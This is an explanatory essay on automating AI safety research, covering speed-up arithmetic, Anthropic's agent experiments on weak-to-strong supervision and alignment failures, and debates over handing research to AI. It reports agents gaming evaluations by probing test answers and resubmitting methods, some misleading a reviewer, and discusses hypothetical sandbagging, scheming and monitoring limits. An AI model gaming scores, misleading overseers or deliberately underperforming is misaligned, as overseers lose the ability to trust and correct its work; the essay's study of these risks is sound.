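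AI companies have largely accepted this argument. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which later disbanded, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says automation is increasingly important for safety research to keep pace with AI that builds itself.

### How safety could fall behind

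Suppose AI can take over 90% of the hours spent making AI more capable, but only 60% of the hours spent on safety. By Amdahl's law, the hours left to people limit the total speed-up. The table shows how much faster each kind of research becomes.

| Speed of AI on its part of the work | Capability research | Safety research | Capability speed-up divided by safety speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
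| Ten times as fast | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Infinitely fast | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

When AI is only twice as fast as people, safety research nearly keeps up. It falls behind as AI gets faster, even though the automated shares stay the same. To restore the balance, a company in the last row would need either four times as many safety researchers or a way for AI to do 90% of the safety work as well.

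The 90% and 60% are invented, and no one has measured the real shares. But there is good reason to expect the safety share to be lower. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A developer can run a benchmark to see whether a model has become better at programming. But if a model might hide its misbehaviour, a better score on a safety test could mean that it has become either safer or better at hiding.

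The table probably overstates the gap, though, because it ignores computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times the research labour makes capability research only 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. If safety research needed hardly any chips, it could still become the full 2.5 times as fast, and the gap would be much smaller. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't help settle this, because it concerns capability on well-specified tasks.

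### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on a real problem in safety research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The paper studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model has to teach a stronger one.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. Its score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

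gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that recovers 23% of that 20-point gap is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 97% is right 79.4% of the time.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. Their best method recovered 97%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

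The two percentages aren't a fair comparison of people and AI. The researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had far more working time and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so they were partly choosing whichever method happened to do well on the test questions, and the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems that the agents had not used to develop it. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, and that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with.

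People chose the problem, prepared the data and decided how to score the results. The scoring turned out to be difficult. In the mathematics test, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so it could ignore the teacher. Agents also found that they could work out the correct answer to a test question by changing their answer to that question alone and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

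Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This seems right for problems whose solutions can be scored. Their experiment is much weaker evidence about the problem it imitates, which is supervising an AI much smarter than its supervisors. Wen and colleagues had the correct labels and could always check how well the student had done, but people supervising such an AI would not have those labels.

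### Ten failures that already had tests

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of work. They chose ten kinds of model misbehavior that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

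For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper. A monitor then checked the code, and the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks' questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

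Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. If a method closed 50% of the distance to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average would be 35%, but the geometric mean is 23%. A method that didn't help at all on one benchmark scored zero overall. Agents therefore gained little from a trick that worked on only one benchmark.

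For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced misbehaviour in longer simulated conversations. But the methods only partly fixed the failures. In repeat runs on sycophancy, for example, agents with the full setup closed only 23% to 29% of the distance to a perfect score.

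For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check. This is probably because it is hard to get a training method right without trying it, not because the researchers' ideas were bad. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the results as a direct comparison, and suggest that people build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods and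 then refine those methods.

It is less clear whether agents need people to suggest directions. In April, giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction led to faster progress and a better final result, because agents without directions crowded into a few approaches. In August, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. However, both groups had read the same published human research and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one approach that built on a 2023 paper.

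In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. This is the paper's most important result in practice, because companies would need current models to help align more capable ones. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which covers only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through the heavy training on other tasks that models usually receive.

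Together, the two experiments suggest that when answers to a problem can be scored reliably, AI can do most of the work between choosing the problem and deciding whether to trust the answer. Neither experiment measured AI's share of safety research as a whole, which depends on how much of that research can be scored this way.

### Safety's share of the computing power

If agents can turn computing power into safety research, the amount that safety receives matters more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power. Raj reports that in the sample week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research.

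If the AI-driven part belongs to the same total, it can't have been more than half of it, because safety took 12% of the AI-driven part but only 6% of the total. Safety must then have taken less than 6% of the rest, so it was a larger share of what AI was doing than of what people were doing directly, at least by this measure.

Computing power is a poor measure of effort, because some kinds of research need far more of it than others. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, and each of the others uses four times as much computing power. Safety then has 20% of the staff but only 6% of the computing power. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing.

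The August experiment shows that some useful safety work needs little computing. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. If each took the standard half hour to train, together they used about 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could provide in less than an hour. Running the agents and the tests took more computing, but the total would still be tiny compared with training a leading model.

The 6% also covers only one week at one company, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. It would be more useful to know whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this, starting by testing AI on both kinds of research and surveying the staff who do each.

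### Handing over the research

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, and Joshua Clymer both wrote essays in 2025 on how people might safely hand safety research to AI. Transformer reports Carlsmith's view that automating alignment research will be crucial for preventing ever-smarter AI from causing havoc. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sketch a plan based partly on the two essays:

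1. People build an AI that can do practical safety research, and confirm that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. The AI and its human colleagues work out how to align a slightly more capable successor and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming.
3. If the risk is low enough, they deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the next one. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

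This plan is attractive because nobody has to work out today how to align a superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says the field doesn't yet know how to do that. He considers it "much easier" to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model could then work on the harder problem.

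But each step relies on the one before. If each handover independently has a 2% chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one in ten handovers is about 18%. The risks could also grow from one generation to the next. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is concerned that occasional misaligned behaviour could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control it.

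The case for delegation also depends on what would happen otherwise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes companies' fear that, without automated safety research, humanity will get "left in the dust". This is a strong reason to delegate if development of more capable AI continues at full speed, but it doesn't show that delegation will work.

### Results that look right and are wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. Much of safety research consists of judgements that people can't reliably check, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. An AI that learns from people's approval learns to produce work they approve of, so where their judgement is unreliable, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones they don't notice.

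AI might also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, so the model being tested could learn what the test is for. Reviewers may also have to hurry because AI produces so much research.

Another danger is adding up results that share a weakness. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming. Its agents then write ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%.

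Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. After reading them, the company still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence about scheming and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, about 50 times as high as before, even though no single paper contains a mistake. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. In the August experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 also did most of the monitoring of agents that ran on the same model.

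Human research has these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But safety researchers can't rely on the same kind of correction, because the test that exposes their error might be the release of a dangerous system.

Those who favour delegation can reply that AI's work is in some ways easier to check than a person's. Agents leave detailed logs, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies can monitor the agents continuously, which people would not accept. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have needed to devise those methods themselves. Current models also make many mistakes that people can catch fairly easily.

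AI could also help with the checking. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether a result is sound, and a person judges only the smaller question that would settle their disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could help if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one. But they object that experts may still disagree about the smaller questions, and that existing methods don't offer a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten papers.

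The warning about hidden errors is convincing for broad conclusions such as "this model is safe to release". Such errors are much less worrying in a new training method that other people can test on other models. A company could therefore delegate many experiments to AI well before it lets AI draw overall conclusions from the results.

### Goals without a score

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data. Both experiments automated empirical research and, to some extent, direct work. People designed the benchmarks, which was conceptual research.

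Some of the most important questions have no benchmark yet. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Chen and colleagues add failures that no one has written a test for because they are new, very rare or too minor in today's models. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. If testing for them took days, agents could no longer try hundreds of ideas in a weekend, and safety research would slow down just as the systems became more dangerous.

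Cotton-Barratt points out that developers might be better at designing training that leads to an aligned system than at measuring whether the system is aligned. If so, choosing whatever does best on the measurement could produce a worse system than following their own judgement.

AI might learn to do this kind of work from tasks that people can score. For example, an AI that becomes very good at predicting the results of existing honesty tests might also be good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm this without some way of judging the new tests. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would let people train AI on tasks that people can't grade well, and they suggest that research might not need "taste", just a large enough variety of ideas. Their experiment supports the suggestion about variety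 only for problems with a score, because without one nobody can tell which ideas are good.

### AI that holds back

An AI with aims of its own could also deliberately do worse safety research than it is capable of, without falsifying anything. In the April experiment, an agent able to recover 97% of the gap could have stopped at 50% and still impressed everyone, because the researchers had managed only 23%. No one could have told from the score alone that the agent was capable of more.

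The usual reply is to give untrusted AI only work that people can check. frmsaul argues that even AI nobody trusts can work on problems with an easily verified numerical result. Checking limits the damage from bad work, but not from mediocre work. Giving the same problem to several models would help reveal one that was holding back, unless they all were. AI control researchers also test whether their monitoring would catch a model that was trying to get around it.

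Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 of their agents' attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method that the paper reports. This is mildly reassuring, but a monitor can only count the cheating it detects. The researchers say their agents weren't trying hard to hide it, so the result is little evidence about a capable AI that did try hard.

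### What people should do now

Cotton-Barratt would not put much effort into speeding up the automation of empirical safety research. That research needs nearly the same skills as capability research, so AI companies will develop those skills anyway. He thinks people should instead decide what the many automated experiments to come ought to measure, and help AI get better at conceptual research, for example by collecting good examples for it to learn from. He argues that if AI could do conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be nearly solved, because AI could then work out how to automate the rest.

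frmsaul wants safety researchers to build many more benchmarks, because companies already have plenty for capability research and improve fastest at what they can measure. That sounds like the opposite advice, but both authors want people to turn vague worries into something that agents can work on. Chen and colleagues suggest automating part of this step too, with a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and turns them into a realistic test.

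Bowkis and colleagues think the priority is to find out whether people can check AI's work on questions whose answers have no clear score. They propose two kinds of practice problem. In one, non-experts use AI to judge work that is hard for them but easy for an expert, whose verdict can then show whether they were right. In the other, AI works on a research question that people answered after the AI's training data ends. One team could also plant errors in a large collection of AI-written papers while another tries to find them. Companies could start all of this today, and the results would show how much of the research they can safely hand over to AI.

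Companies could also reserve computing power for safety research, so that agents can start as soon as they are good enough. In the example of 90% and 60%, more agents would speed up the 60% of safety work that AI can do, but even unlimited computing power couldn't make safety research more than 2.5 times as fast. Reserved computing power therefore helps most if people have already prepared good problems and ways to check the answers.

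The remaining option is to slow the development of more capable systems. Suppose the next system needs ten years of capability research and ten years of safety research at the old pace. At the maximum speed-ups, the capability research takes one year and the safety research takes four, so the developer would have to wait three years to release the system safely. If better tests and checking let AI do 80% of the safety work instead of 60%, the safety research would take two years and the developer would have to wait one year.

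The Decoder reports that Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI so that alignment research can catch up. Anthropic argues for a pause that others could verify. A company that paused alone might lose its lead to a less careful competitor.
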